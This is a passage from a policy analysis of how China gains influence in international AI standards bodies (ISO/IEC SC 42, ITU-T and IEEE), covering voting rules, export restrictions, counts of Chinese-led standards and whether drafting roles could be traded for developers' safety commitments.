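| Framework for human-machine teaming | Japan | None | Brazil |
| Guidance on the quality of generative AI output data | India | Australia, Germany, UK, US | Austria, Brazil, Luxembourg, Switzerland |

All six requests went through. Under the current Directives, such a committee decision needs only a simple majority, so two objections were far too few to block one. Even the four objections to the Indian proposal on generative AI output would defeat it in a proposal ballot only if fewer than 12 members cast votes that counted. The resolutions request the ballots but do not give their results. If project 25623 is the model description framework, as seems likely, the Chinese proposal also passed its ballot.

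There are some grounds for suspecting bias. The United States objected to the Chinese proposal and to all three Indian ones, but not to those with Japanese or Korean nominees. The Chinese proposal also had the most abstentions, with seven.

Other details of the meeting fit that explanation poorly. The most contested proposal had an Indian nominee. Britain and Germany objected to the Korean one, and Britain also objected to a nine-month extension for a document with a German editor. Japan opposed more time for a report with a Japanese co-editor. The committee also reappointed many project editors, including Xiaoqi Cao and Ruiqi Li from China, and the resolutions record no objection, although a delegation that opposed Chinese editors on principle could have objected then.

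The meeting cannot settle the question either way, partly because all six nominees came from Asia and no comparable request had a British or American nominee. An American became editor of a preliminary study without objection, but a preliminary study does not commit the committee to a standard. The resolutions also do not record the delegations' reasons. Delegations may have thought that an outline was immature, that a proposal overlapped with existing work, or that SC 42 already had too many projects. The abstentions are just as ambiguous, since the Directives encourage national bodies to abstain when they lack expertise or agreement at home.

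The written justifications that national bodies submit with votes against a proposal would be better evidence. If the same delegations cited technical weaknesses to oppose Indian and Chinese projects but accepted similar weaknesses in other projects, that would be a sign of bias.

At Versailles, the two countries that might be expected to resist a Chinese nominee could not stop the committee from supporting one. The resolutions also show how delegates see nominees at this stage, identifying each by name and country but not by employer.

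### Whether SC 42 can weigh a firm's safety record

The provisions of the Directives on voting, project leaders, editors and leadership selection do not mention the safety record of a candidate's employer. They set almost no qualifications for project leaders, and editors must belong to the working group. ISO/IEC have detailed selection criteria for chairs, convenors and committee managers, but not for project leaders or editors. These criteria, which include a "good reputation in the sector" for chairs and convenors, concern the candidate rather than their employer. The national body applies them when it nominates someone, so SAC would judge whether a Chinese candidate for convenor met them.

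Delegates receive little information about an employer's record. The ballot form for TS 25568 gives Qing An's name and email address but nothing about qualifications. A delegate could guess the employer, Alibaba, from the address but would have to look elsewhere for what the company had promised about its models.

However, these provisions do not prevent a national body from considering a safety record. Each body decides its own vote and need not explain its support. A body that votes against a proposal must justify its vote in writing, but the secretariat "shall not make any judgements about the validity" of that statement. A body could write that the proposed leader's employer had broken a public safety promise, and its vote would count.

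The proposal stage is the only point at which a national body could vote against a standard because of how a company tests its own models. In later ballots, a vote against has to come with technical comments, and a complaint about a company's testing would probably not qualify. If the comments are not clearly technical, the committee manager contacts the national body, and if they cannot agree, the matter goes to the management board.

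Voting against the proposal is also a crude response, because it rejects the document along with its leader. A delegation that cares about safety may want guidance on generative AI risks, whoever drafts it. It could vote for the project and then argue for a different leader when the committee makes the appointment. The Directives set no special threshold for that decision, so the default simple majority, 16 of 30 votes, presumably applies.

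Convenorships are more open to competition. A convenor serves a term of up to three years, and the committee must call for other candidates before reappointing them. If more than one person stands, members can choose between them for any reason, including an employer's safety record.

An appeal is a more remote possibility. A P-member can challenge a committee's action as contrary to public interests such as safety, health or the environment. But appeals are meant for the committee's own decisions, and an appeal against a decision on a proposal or draft must raise a question of principle or a threat to the reputation of ISO or IEC. An appeal based on the conduct of an editor's employer would be hard to justify, and work on the project would continue during the appeal.

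No foreign government or company can guarantee a Chinese developer a drafting role in return for a safety commitment, because a committee decides, and each country on it has one vote. With 30 members voting, a group of countries would need 20 votes to secure a project and about 16 to secure its leader. A smaller group could still change the odds a little by promising to support a developer's nominee if the developer kept its commitments and to oppose the nominee if it did not.

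SAC has more direct control because most Chinese engineers can take part in SC 42 only if SAC nominates them. No rule on nominating experts or project leaders prevents SAC from first asking whether their employers have kept their safety commitments.

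## How voice is gained in the ITU and the IEEE, and when it has been withheld

Chinese companies do not need SAC's nomination to join the ITU and the IEEE, and several lead AI projects there. When the US government restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, standards bodies and American companies had to decide whether they could still work with the company. Their response is the best available evidence on whether anyone can withhold influence from a Chinese firm, and with what consequences.

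### Joining the ITU and getting a text approved

Companies, research institutes and industry associations can join the ITU's standards arm, ITU-T, as sector members. Sector members can submit proposals, take part in drafting and supply editors alongside member governments. A company needs its own government's approval to join, so a Chinese firm's admission depends on Beijing, and foreign governments have no say in it.

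ITU members draft standards, called Recommendations, in ten study groups. Study Group 21, on multimedia, leads the work on AI techniques, including generative AI and federated learning (training a shared model without pooling the data). Study Group 17, on security, leads on deepfakes and personal data. Temporary focus groups explore subjects such as AI in health or farming, but they cannot approve a Recommendation. *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (呼, 杨 and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI standards worldwide that CAICT staff wrote for the World Internet Conference, describes this division of work and counts more than 120 AI-related ITU standards by April 2025.

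The ITU has two approval procedures, and governments have much more power in one than in the other. Technical texts usually follow the Alternative Approval Process. Once a study group agrees that a text is ready, the ITU posts it online for four weeks so that governments and sector members can comment. If nobody makes a substantive comment, the text is approved without a vote. If somebody does, the experts revise the text and post it again, or return it to a study group meeting, where it takes at least two Member States to stop it.

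Texts with policy or regulatory implications follow the Traditional Approval Process. The ITU first consults all Member States, and at least 70 per cent of those that reply must agree that the study group may consider approval. A single Member State at the meeting can then block the text. Companies can argue for or against the text but have no part in the decision.

A method for testing AI agents would probably go through the quick approval procedure, where a Chinese company needs little more than an absence of serious objections. A text on the level of risk at which governments should restrict a model would probably go through the traditional procedure, where the United States could block it alone. A foreign government can't keep a Chinese company out of the ITU, but it can sometimes prevent that company's text from becoming a Recommendation. It could make its consent depend on the company's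 safety record, but withholding consent would also deny the text to every other country that wanted it.

### What Chinese organisations lead in the ITU

CAICT is the most active Chinese organisation in this work. It leads the Chinese group that mirrors Study Group 21 and, 呼 and colleagues report, has advanced 100 international standards through it, 53 of them published and 47 in progress. They include families of standards on evaluating large models, AI platforms, generative AI and "digital humans" (computer-generated presenters and assistants). The count comes from CAICT's own staff, and "advancing" a standard could mean anything from leading the project to supporting it.

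Companies tend to lead on subjects where they already have a product. China Telecom, a state-owned operator, leads a Study Group 21 project on how to evaluate services that detect fake video. The draft covers technical requirements, performance indicators and test methods. China Telecom has also deployed its own detection system in several Chinese provinces and some markets abroad. Buyers who later require a detector to meet the standard will be using criteria that China Telecom helped to define.

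China Telecom has also influenced the ITU's agenda. Member States meet every four years at the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly to decide what ITU-T should work on. For the October 2024 assembly, China Telecom led the drafting of seven proposals, close to half of China's total, that went forward as joint proposals of the Asia-Pacific region. One of them, which it prepared with CAICT and others, became a new resolution supporting standards work on AI in telecommunications. China Telecom's text had the support of the Chinese delegation and then of neighbouring governments before the full assembly considered it, so any delegation opposing it would have had to oppose the region's joint proposal.

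Much of this influence seems to have met little resistance. Exovera's *A New "Great Game"?* (2022), a study that Congress required NIST to commission, found that China submitted a disproportionate share of contributions and work items in ITU-T, while no single country was as dominant in ISO. It attributed this partly to China's use of "non-competitive opportunities". Exovera belongs to an American defence contractor, and its figures are several years old. But the explanation fits the Alternative Approval Process, which favours those who keep submitting uncontested texts. It also fits Fort's observation that several large American companies have left the ITU's standards work. Those companies gave up influence they could have used to oppose Chinese proposals.

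### How the IEEE votes

An IEEE standard starts when a standards committee in one of the institute's technical societies submits a request. If the IEEE Standards Association's Standards Board approves it, a working group writes the draft. In an individual project, people take part and vote in their own name, whoever employs them. In an entity project, the members are companies and other organisations, each with one vote.

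A finished draft goes to a separate balloting group. At least 75 per cent of the group must return a ballot, and at least 75 per cent of the votes for or against must be in favour. In a group of 40 where everyone votes for or against, it takes 11 votes against to defeat the draft. The working group must respond to comments and circulate the changes for another vote, so an early objection often leads to new wording rather than defeat.

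The IEEE also forbids any one interest to dominate. Each member of a balloting group belongs to an interest category, such as producers, users or academics, and no category may make up more than a third of the group. A group of 40 could therefore include at most 13 producers. Voting together, they could not approve a standard by themselves, but they could block one, because approval would reach only 67.5 per cent even if everyone else voted for it.

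These categories describe a member's commercial role, not its nationality. A group in which every producer was Chinese would satisfy the rule as long as producers made up no more than a third of the group. The IEEE also has a broader ban on dominance that covers working groups, and someone could use it against companies that voted as a bloc. But the complainant would have to show that the bloc had prevented fair consideration of other views, and a firm's conduct outside the committee would not be relevant.

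### How WeBank came to lead a standard

WeBank, an online bank in Shenzhen co-founded by Tencent, led the IEEE's guide to federated learning. The technique was useful to the bank because lenders could build better credit models by learning from one another's customers, but privacy rules and commercial caution prevent them from exchanging the records. Google researchers had introduced the term in 2016, and WeBank's AI team, under its chief AI officer Qiang Yang, adapted the idea for use between companies.

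WeBank sought an IEEE standard for federated machine learning before it had released any software for the technique. The Standards Board authorised the project, P3652.1, in December 2018, and WeBank released its open-source software, FATE, in early 2019. Yang chaired the working group, whose guide to the technique's architecture and applications the IEEE published in March 2021 as IEEE 3652.1-2020. WeBank got the leading role because it asked early for a standard on a subject its researchers were already working on. The IEEE's procedures did not require it to promise anything about how it tested its own models.

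SenseTime, a Hong Kong-listed company best known for facial recognition, has taken the same route more often. According to 呼 and colleagues, it leads or plays a leading part in IEEE projects on computer vision (P3110), face recognition (P2945) and AI chips (P3375), as well as several on augmented reality and digital humans. The US Commerce Department put SenseTime on its Entity List in October 2019, so suppliers need a licence to send it anything covered by American export rules, including technical information. The listing evidently did not end SenseTime's work in the IEEE, which is governed by American law.

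### The IEEE's restriction on Huawei staff

The Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. The IEEE is incorporated in New York, so its officers had to work out whether an email or a conversation with a Huawei engineer might now be an illegal export.

In a statement on 19 May, the IEEE Standards Association confirmed that a listed company could still attend public sessions, propose technology, comment on drafts, keep its membership and vote. It relied on an exclusion in the export rules for information released at meetings open to the interested public. Listed companies could not join closed technical discussions, and the association left each company's lawyers to judge private conversations between engineers. A revised statement on 23 May kept these terms.

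The IEEE was stricter about its journals. On 22 May it announced that people from listed companies could not see other authors' submissions until the papers had been accepted for publication, so they could not serve as ordinary peer reviewers. They also could not order an IEEE coffee mug for shipment from the United States. The IEEE cited legal risk, since breaches of the export rules can bring fines or prison.

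The decision provoked a strong backlash from Chinese scientists, according to the South China Morning Post. The China Computer Federation, the country's professional society for computer scientists, threatened to withdraw its cooperation. Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees* reports that the threat covered all dealings with the IEEE, but siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*, citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that it covered only the publications division.

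The IEEE restored the reviewing and editing roles on 2 June, after the US government clarified that export controls did not apply to IEEE publishing (IEEE, 2019). The restriction had lasted 11 days. Because the clarification and the backlash came together, it is hard to say how much the backlash contributed to the reversal. The IEEE had tried to exclude Huawei's staff from reviewing papers, not from writing standards.

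One surviving rule shows how a company's status can follow its representatives. The questions and answers that the IEEE issued with the June statement cover engineers who work for an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company. The IEEE ignores the parent when such an engineer takes part in an individual project, but in an entity project it treats the engineer as an employee of the listed company, because the parent can take over the subsidiary's membership and direct its vote. Influence would be easier to exchange for safety commitments in entity projects, where the company that made the promise is also the member.

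### The American export rules

The US government spent the next five years loosening the restrictions as they applied to standards, largely because they were hurting American participants.

A temporary licence of 22 May 2019 let American companies work with Huawei on 5G standards. It did not cover AI standards, so engineers in AI committees had to rely on the general exclusion for open meetings. In August the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an advisory opinion on what this exclusion covered. The Bureau replaced the opinion with a rule the following June.

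The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) allowed American companies to share some technology with Huawei and 114 affiliates without a licence in order to develop standards in recognised standards organisations. It covered only the least sensitive technology, which is either not on the US control list or controlled solely for anti-terrorism reasons. The Bureau argued that American companies' proposals would receive full consideration only if the companies could work in these organisations.

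The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020), which represents American chip companies, agreed with that reasoning and told the Bureau that the restrictions had particularly affected its members. The new rule still left a large gap because it named only Huawei and its affiliates. It did not protect American engineers who shared technology with SenseTime or with iFlytek, a speech-recognition company added to the Entity List on the same day. Both were more active in AI standards than many of Huawei's affiliates.

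The Bureau narrowed the gap in September 2022 by extending the exemption to most companies on the list. But it left out those listed under other provisions of the export rules, and it had added more than 400 such companies since June 2020. In July 2024 the Bureau removed qualifying standards work from the scope of the export rules altogether (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The exclusion applies whichever company receives the information, but the information must be of the same low sensitivity, with an addition for some cryptography. The standard must also be public already, or its drafters must intend to publish it. The exclusion also covers testing products against a published standard, which earlier rules had left unclear.

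The Bureau acknowledged that the earlier rules had led American companies to stop sharing information in international bodies, and that standards bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. One organisation expected its legal department to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend. Another respondent worried that large Chinese companies, once shut out, would not share the security flaws they discovered. The Bureau concluded that losing American leadership in standards was a far greater danger to national security than releasing low-level technology.

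Most of this evidence came from companies and standards organisations that wanted looser rules, and the Bureau responded to only nine relevant comments on the 2022 version. It published no count of missed meetings or lost proposals. Still, the Bureau administers the restrictions and would normally have reason to defend them, so its account strongly supports the open-access view that excluding Chinese companies from standards work damages the side that excludes them.

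The Bureau also observed that participants usually know which country a standards proposal comes from, but not which companies the engineers work for. If so, a delegate often could not reward an engineer for an employer's safety commitments. The observation does not fit entity projects in the IEEE, where companies are the members, but it matches the resolutions from Versailles, which listed SC 42's nominees by name and country.

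### The European Union's change to voting

The European Union took a narrower approach, changing voting rules only in three regional bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022) applies to their work on standards that the European Commission requests in support of EU law. Since 9 July 2023, only national bodies from the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) may take certain decisions on this work, including whether to accept a request and whether to adopt the resulting standard (CEN and CENELEC, 2023).

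According to the recitals, which EU Monitor reproduces, the change is needed so that these decisions take account of the Union's "interests, policy objectives and values". Agence Europe (2022) described the aim more bluntly, as stopping national bodies from other countries from hindering the work. The rule has no end date and excludes voters based on where they come from, regardless of their conduct.

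The EU's voting restriction had the most effect in ETSI, the telecommunications body, where companies vote directly and Huawei has long been active. In CEN and CENELEC, Chinese organisations already had no vote, and the restriction mainly affected the national bodies of European neighbours such as Britain, Switzerland and Turkey. The EU has therefore probably lost some goodwill and expertise from friendly countries. That loss seems small beside the one caused by the American restrictions, since outsiders can still contribute to the drafting and companies that want to sell in Europe have a strong reason to follow the standards.

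The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, so the restriction covers the main European work on AI, but it does not shut out Chinese influence entirely. The two bodies' joint AI committee had published 15 standards by June 2025, 12 of them adopted from ISO and IEC, 呼 and colleagues report. A Chinese editor in SC 42 could therefore contribute to a text that European bodies later adopt, although those bodies would hold the final vote on a standard requested by the Commission.

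### Who can refuse, and on what grounds

The EU could withhold votes because its laws give the standards it requests their force. Nobody has the same control over the three international bodies.

| | SC 42 (ISO/IEC) | ITU-T | IEEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | National bodies, which nominate experts from companies | Governments, and companies with their own government's approval | Individuals and organisations that meet the participation rules and pay any fees |
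| Who can keep a Chinese company out | SAC, by not nominating its staff | The Chinese government | The IEEE, if US law requires it |
| Who can stop its text | More than a third of the P-members whose votes count, at most stages | One Member State for policy texts; two for technical texts that reach a meeting | More than a quarter of those voting for or against |
| Usual grounds for refusal | A written reason at the proposal stage, technical reasons later | A government's own judgement for policy texts; comments on the substance for technical ones | Objections to the draft, dominance by one interest, or US law |

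A developer's safety record is not among the usual grounds in any of the three. Governments have excluded companies for national security reasons, and a safety commitment does not protect against that. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025, citing its contribution to China's military modernisation. The 2024 rule still lets American engineers discuss most standards work with Zhipu's staff. So *q* in the earlier inequality, the chance of gaining influence without making a commitment, stayed high even for companies the US government was trying to restrict.

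Foreign participants can still offer or refuse support for particular projects, but this would have little effect on a Chinese developer unless they acted together in several bodies at once, because the developer can take its proposal elsewhere. Chinese organisations already follow several bodies. At CESI's Beijing symposium on 8 April 2026, Huawei reported on SC 42, CAICT on the ITU, and Alibaba on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical protocols, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026). Alibaba's report covered how AI agents work together and stay secure. The ITU already has a Recommendation on evaluating general-purpose agents, F.748.46, so a company that failed to win support for an agent standard in SC 42 could try its Study Group 21 next.

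## How much weight China already has, and who in China wants more

Influence over standards can only reward a developer that wants it and doesn't already have it. Chinese officials publish large figures for China's role in AI standards, while European observers in Beijing publish much smaller ones. The figures differ mostly because they cover different committees and documents. They describe the influence of state institutes and large, established companies, which include few of the firms best known for training large models.

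### The regulator's 78 standards

On 24 November 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), SAC's parent agency, announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides these into 29 general standards, on topics such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 for particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing. Other Chinese outlets repeated the figure, but they were reporting the same press conference, so the only source is SAMR's count of its own work.

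"Led" (牵头, to take the lead) covers unfinished work. *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (王, 2026) quotes SAMR as leading the research and drafting of the documents, which does not imply that they have been published. The word presumably means that a Chinese organisation proposed a document or that a Chinese expert runs the project. It cannot mean that China controls the project, which belongs to the committee. SAMR described TS 25568, the guidance on generative AI risks, as something China had "jointly developed with multiple countries".

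The fullest account is *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (人民日报海外版, 2026), an article in the overseas edition of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. Its examples are at different stages. In manufacturing, the first part of a series on predictive maintenance (using data from machines to forecast when they will fail) has been published. A standard on AI in the running of cities, involving experts from 16 countries, and a guide to smart warehousing have only just been approved as projects.

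The 49 industry standards belong to committees that have little to do with SC 42. China founded the ISO committee on innovative logistics and holds its secretariat, along with those of three subcommittees under the joint committee on sustainable cities. Chinese experts also hold senior posts in the IEC committee on industrial automation. That committee's new subcommittee on smart manufacturing elected a Chinese expert as its first chair in 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese expert elected inaugural chair of new IEC subcommittee on advanced manufacturing*. China also leads an ISO working group on water management that has published general guidelines and a standard on data.

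Some of these documents are only loosely related to AI. A water company could probably follow the data standard without using any machine learning. The sectors that SAMR singled out have little bearing on how a developer tests a large model for dangerous capabilities.

The newspaper also reports that SAMR and the industry ministry plan to translate 78 Chinese national AI standards into 12 languages. These are domestic documents, separate from the 78 international standards, and do not count toward China's record in ISO and IEC.

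### Reconciling the counts

SESEC's December 2025 report covers only SC 42. It credits Chinese experts with leading six published documents there and five unfinished ones.

| Count | Who gives it, and when | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 78 standards led | SAMR, November 2026 | ISO and IEC documents on AI and its industrial uses, finished or not |
| 11 documents led | SESEC, December 2025 | SC 42 only, with six published and five unfinished |
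| Almost 400 experts | SAMR, November 2026 | All ISO and IEC work on AI |
| 155 registrations | SAMR, November 2026 | SC 42 only, and one person may count more than once |
| 106 experts | SESEC, July 2025 | People registered in SC 42 |

Most of the gap between 78 and 11 comes from the 49 industry standards. The other 18 are general standards (29 minus SESEC's 11). Some of these may be SC 42 projects that began after December 2025, and others belong to different committees. The newspaper's examples of general work include several standards on affective computing, in which a system recognises and responds to human emotions, but SESEC's list has none. *China's approach to AI standardisation* (Zhu, 2024) lists a Chinese national standard on the subject as a "user interface model", so the international work probably takes place in JTC 1's subcommittee on user interfaces.

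The 29 may also include projects that no committee has yet voted to develop. In July 2026, China registered several preliminary projects on how people interact with machines, including control by eye movement and by electrical signals from muscles. SAMR did not say whether it had counted them.

The 155 registrations in SC 42 are counted in 人次 ("person-times"), so an engineer who sits in two working groups could count twice. SESEC reported 106 registered individuals in July 2025, 23 of whom had joined during 2024. If the number of people had not changed since then, 155 registrations would mean that each person sat in about one and a half groups on average. The change from 106 to 155 therefore can't safely be read as growth of almost half.

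If the almost 400 experts include everyone in SC 42, at least about 240 of them work only in other committees. That is about three-fifths of the total, and industry standards make up a similar share of the 78. The 400 are a small part of China's standards workforce. 环球网, a Chinese news site, reports that more than 14,000 Chinese experts had registered for international standards work of all kinds by 2025.

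SAMR's and SESEC's counts are less independent than they seem, because SESEC's figures come from presentations by CESI, which works closely with SAMR. ISO's public records confirm individual convenors, editors and proposals, but they do not classify documents by the country that led them.

### What China leads in SC 42

The 11 documents that SESEC lists are mostly about data, computing and measurement. The six published ones cover:

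- a process for managing data quality, which CESI reports that European bodies have adopted
- the controllability of automated AI systems
- the performance of systems that sort items into categories
- the architecture of knowledge engineering, which organises facts so that machines can use them
- computing devices for machine learning
- computational approaches to AI

Only the documents on data quality and knowledge engineering are full International Standards. Those on controllability and classification performance are technical specifications, and the other two are technical reports, which provide information but set no requirements.

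Two of the five unfinished documents are the guidance on generative AI risks and the framework for describing machine-learning models that met objections at Versailles. Two others cover training models more efficiently and adding knowledge to pretrained models. The fifth extends the document on classification performance to other tasks and keeps its number, 4213, so the eleven documents cover ten subjects.

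Two of the eleven are mainly about safety, one on controllability and one on generative AI risks, and both are technical specifications. This matters for the proposed exchange because a Chinese company can gain a good deal of influence in SC 42 by working on chips or data formats, without its engineers ever discussing how it decides whether a model is safe to release.

The six Chinese-led documents make up about 13 per cent of the 45 standards that SC 42, the ISO/IEC JTC 1 subcommittee, had published by April 2026. That seems a fair share for one of the two leading AI countries, perhaps a low one, and it falls well short of control of the committee.

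### Which posts China holds

SAMR reported that Chinese experts convene two of SC 42's five working groups. According to SESEC, these are the groups on data and on computational approaches, and the latter also has a Chinese secretary.

| Working group | Subject | Convenor's country |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards, including terminology | Ireland |
| WG 2 | Data | China |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | Ireland |
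| WG 4 | Uses and applications | Japan |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | China |

The 40 per cent leaves out the joint working groups that SC 42 shares with other committees. SESEC counts six, and they handle some of the subjects closest to safety practice. Adam Leon Smith, from the United Kingdom, convenes the group writing a series on testing AI systems. At Versailles, SC 42 approved another joint group to write guidance on checking whether AI systems meet a standard, and named a Swiss co-convenor. If China convenes none of the joint groups, its share is two of eleven, or 18 per cent.

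China seems to have gained one of its two convenorships recently. At the end of the Versailles meeting, SC 42 thanked 12 convenors by name. Only one of them, Ning Sun of the group on computational approaches, was from China. Fourteen months later, SESEC reported that the data group had a Chinese convenor.

China's share is lower among project editors. SC 42 reappointed people to 27 editing posts at Versailles, and two of these went to Chinese editors, for the documents on controllability and knowledge engineering. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had four posts each, Korea had three, and Canada, India and the United States had two each, like China. Two people held two posts each, so there were 25 editors in total.

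The list understates China's role somewhat. It covers only reappointments, so it omits Wanzhong Ma's new nomination. It also omits the Chinese-led documents on data quality and computing devices, although both came out in 2024. Even so, China's 40 per cent share of convenors, taken alone, overstates its influence, because its share of editors is only 7 per cent and editors spend more time on the text.

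Americans still hold the posts that oversee the whole committee. ANSI runs the secretariat, and ISO lists Wael William Diab as chair until the end of 2027. ANSI also nominated Laura Lindsay, who will chair the parent committee, JTC 1, from 2027 to 2029, according to JSA's *Resolutions adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026), a Japanese edition of ISO's decisions.

China is also active in JTC 1, whose plenary it hosted in Chengdu in November 2025. SESEC counted more than 100 delegates, 29 of them Chinese, though a host country can always send more people. SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* reports that the meeting set up a temporary group, convened by Pan Gang from China, on neuromorphic computing, which imitates the brain's structure.

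The most relevant post for a bargain over safety is convenor of the trustworthiness group, because TS 25568 belongs to that group. SC 42 appointed the current convenor, David Filip, for 2025–2027 with no recorded objection. The Chinese mirror committee wants leading roles in trustworthiness, so a Chinese bid for the post in late 2027 is plausible. Diab's term as chair and the terms of the convenors of WG 1, WG 4 and the testing group end at about the same time, so delegations that wanted to trade their support would have more posts to bargain over than in most years.

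### What the state wants

The state's formal target for international standards work is easy to meet. In June 2024, the industry ministry (MIIT) and three other agencies, including SAC, issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*. By 2026, they wanted China to produce more than 50 new national and industry standards, involve more than 1,000 companies in promoting standards, and "participate in the formulation of at least 20 international standards".

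Participating in a standard is a much smaller role than leading one. China's experts sit in all of SC 42's working groups, so on a generous reading of "participating", China passed the target of 20 standards long before the deadline. SAMR's claim to have led 78 suggests that officials now judge the work by how many standards China leads. The target's stated purpose in the guidelines is to promote the global development of the AI industry, and safety and governance make up one of the seven parts of the planned standards system.

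The state also puts far more work into domestic standards than into international ones. By December 2025 the planned Chinese system contained 344 national and sector standards, while China was leading or had led 11 SC 42 documents. The mirror committee's working group on international standards had adopted only two key SC 42 texts by July 2025, on terminology and on management systems. Across all fields, China follows international standards much more closely. Sun Wei, deputy head of SAMR's standards innovation department, said China had converted over 83 per cent of international standards into national ones by the end of 2024.

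Plans for the following years are more ambitious but less specific. Sun told 环球网 that China would seek a breakthrough in international governance during the 2026–2030 five-year plan, drawing on its permanent seats in ISO, IEC and the ITU. The mirror committee wants to submit more proposals to SC 42, turn Chinese standards into international ones and win acceptance abroad for its AI benchmarks. According to SESEC, the committee also wants stronger ties with foreign standards bodies to create more opportunities for Chinese products.

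An earlier failure helps explain the emphasis on starting early. In 2003, China planned to require every wireless device sold in the country to use its own security protocol, WAPI, instead of the one used with Wi-Fi. According to Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin's *Strategic technology competition revisited*, the plan provoked a backlash abroad and nearly led to a WTO dispute. China compromised, and Wi-Fi became the normal choice there too, although government departments still have to use WAPI. The paper attributes the failure partly to timing, since Wi-Fi was already spreading when the government stepped in.

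They argue that governments can only influence such contests while several technologies are still competing. CESI made a similar point about AI in its 2018 white paper, which described the early stage of international work as an opening for China. Zhu connects this with a wish to become a "norm-maker" after decades of adopting rules written by others. Officials with this ambition have reason to value a convenorship even if no company profits from it.

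The state can spread Chinese standards without relying on votes in SC 42. China has begun joint AI standards projects with Laos and Cambodia, and the first 15 translated national standards include versions in Lao and Khmer. A working group with Russia is studying how to evaluate large models. Zhu and his co-authors see a growing focus on developing countries, partly because Western markets have become harder for Chinese companies to enter. If these efforts succeed, influence in the committees becomes somewhat less valuable to Beijing as well.

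### Who does the work, and who pays

China's standards system is "state-guided but enterprise-led", in Zhu's words. When he wrote, all the national AI standards in force had been issued under CESI's name, but research institutes and private companies had drafted them. He traces this partly to a 2017 revision of the standards law, which encourages companies and institutes to take part. In his account, the state issues plans, supports the drafting and then supervises the result.

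Anyone negotiating over Chinese influence would therefore face both the state standards bodies and the companies, which have different aims. CESI can offer a company a place on a delegation, but it needs the company's engineers to do the drafting. The company needs SAC's nomination to enter SC 42, and it will send people only if the work is worth their time.

According to a United States Studies Centre study, the Chinese state has offered companies tax credits or subsidies based on how many experts they send to standards bodies or how many proposals they submit. The study relies on earlier accounts and lists these incentives among several tactics behind foreign concern about China. It is unclear how much of this money has gone to AI work, or whether any has gone to developers of large models.

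Payments of this kind make the headline counts harder to interpret. A company paid for each proposal has a reason to file weak ones, which would raise China's totals without adding much influence. A long list of proposals from such a company is also poor evidence that the company itself cares about the outcome. The same study recommends that Australia and the United States subsidize standards work too, through research tax credits.

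A subsidy also makes a drafting role more valuable to the company, which should make the role a stronger incentive for safety commitments. But the company gets the money without promising anything about its models, and the foreign delegations that might support its projects have no say over the payment.

### What the companies want

Companies' own complaints are about selling abroad. According to SESEC, CESI's symposium in April 2026 addressed three problems among Chinese AI companies expanding overseas: they did not match international standards well enough, struggled to adapt to foreign rules, and coordinated poorly between their products and their standards work. Participants concluded that standards had become critical for entering foreign markets and for having test results recognised there. Sun made a similar complaint in November about the difficulty of getting certified under each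 country's laws and standards.

A company can solve this problem without influence over standards. If a European hospital wants a supplier to meet a standard, the supplier has to read it, change its procedures and pass an audit. Helping to write the standard makes this easier but isn't required. Some of the firms at the symposium may therefore have wanted help complying with foreign rules more than a larger role in writing them.

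In China's domestic committees, companies argue over a draft standard when their products are at stake. At a workshop in Beijing the same month, more than 80 experts from 50 organisations reviewed ten draft standards on AI chips and computing. Feedback on a proposal for a common programming model for different chips was overwhelmingly negative, because the proposal demanded more than many of the major chipmakers could deliver and they would have borne the cost of complying.

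Attendance at the symposium, and the division of labour there, give the best available map of who works where.

| Organisation | Main body | Evidence of its role |
|---|---|---|
| CESI | SC 42 | Runs the mirror committee and led the delegation to JTC 1 in Chengdu |
| Huawei | SC 42 | Reported on the committee at the 2026 symposium |
| Alibaba | Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and SC 42 | Reported on agent standards at the symposium; its staff help to draft TS 25568 |
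| CAICT | ITU | Reported on the ITU at the symposium; leads the Chinese group that mirrors Study Group 21 |
| China Telecom | ITU | Leads a project on detecting fake video |
| SenseTime and WeBank | IEEE | Have led projects on computer vision and federated learning |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu | None identified | No leading role in the records of these bodies' AI work described here |

Other companies named at the symposium were Xiaomi, iFlytek, SenseTime, Hisense, ZTE, Ant Group and Sangfor. Most of them make devices, network equipment or software for businesses. Contributors to the 2025 survey of AI standards by CAICT staff, which SESEC hosts, were a similar mix that included phone makers, a car company, the Beijing branch of the state electricity grid and all three national telecommunications operators.

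### Where the model developers are

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu are among the Chinese companies best known for training large language models, but SESEC names none of them among the companies at the symposium. SESEC mentions DeepSeek once in its account of the December 2025 standards week, where a CESI official cited the company's model as an example of China's progress. The drafters of TS 25568 whom SESEC could identify came from Alibaba Cloud.

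Between 2017 and 2022, the Chinese government selected 23 companies for a "national AI team", according to Zhu. Each one runs an open platform in a particular field, such as driving for Baidu or medical imaging for Tencent, and gives smaller companies access to data, software tools and computing power. Zhu argues that the smaller companies come to depend on these tools, which strengthens the leading companies' power to set standards in practice. The newer model developers are not on the list, but DeepSeek and Moonshot could not have been, because they did not exist until 2023.

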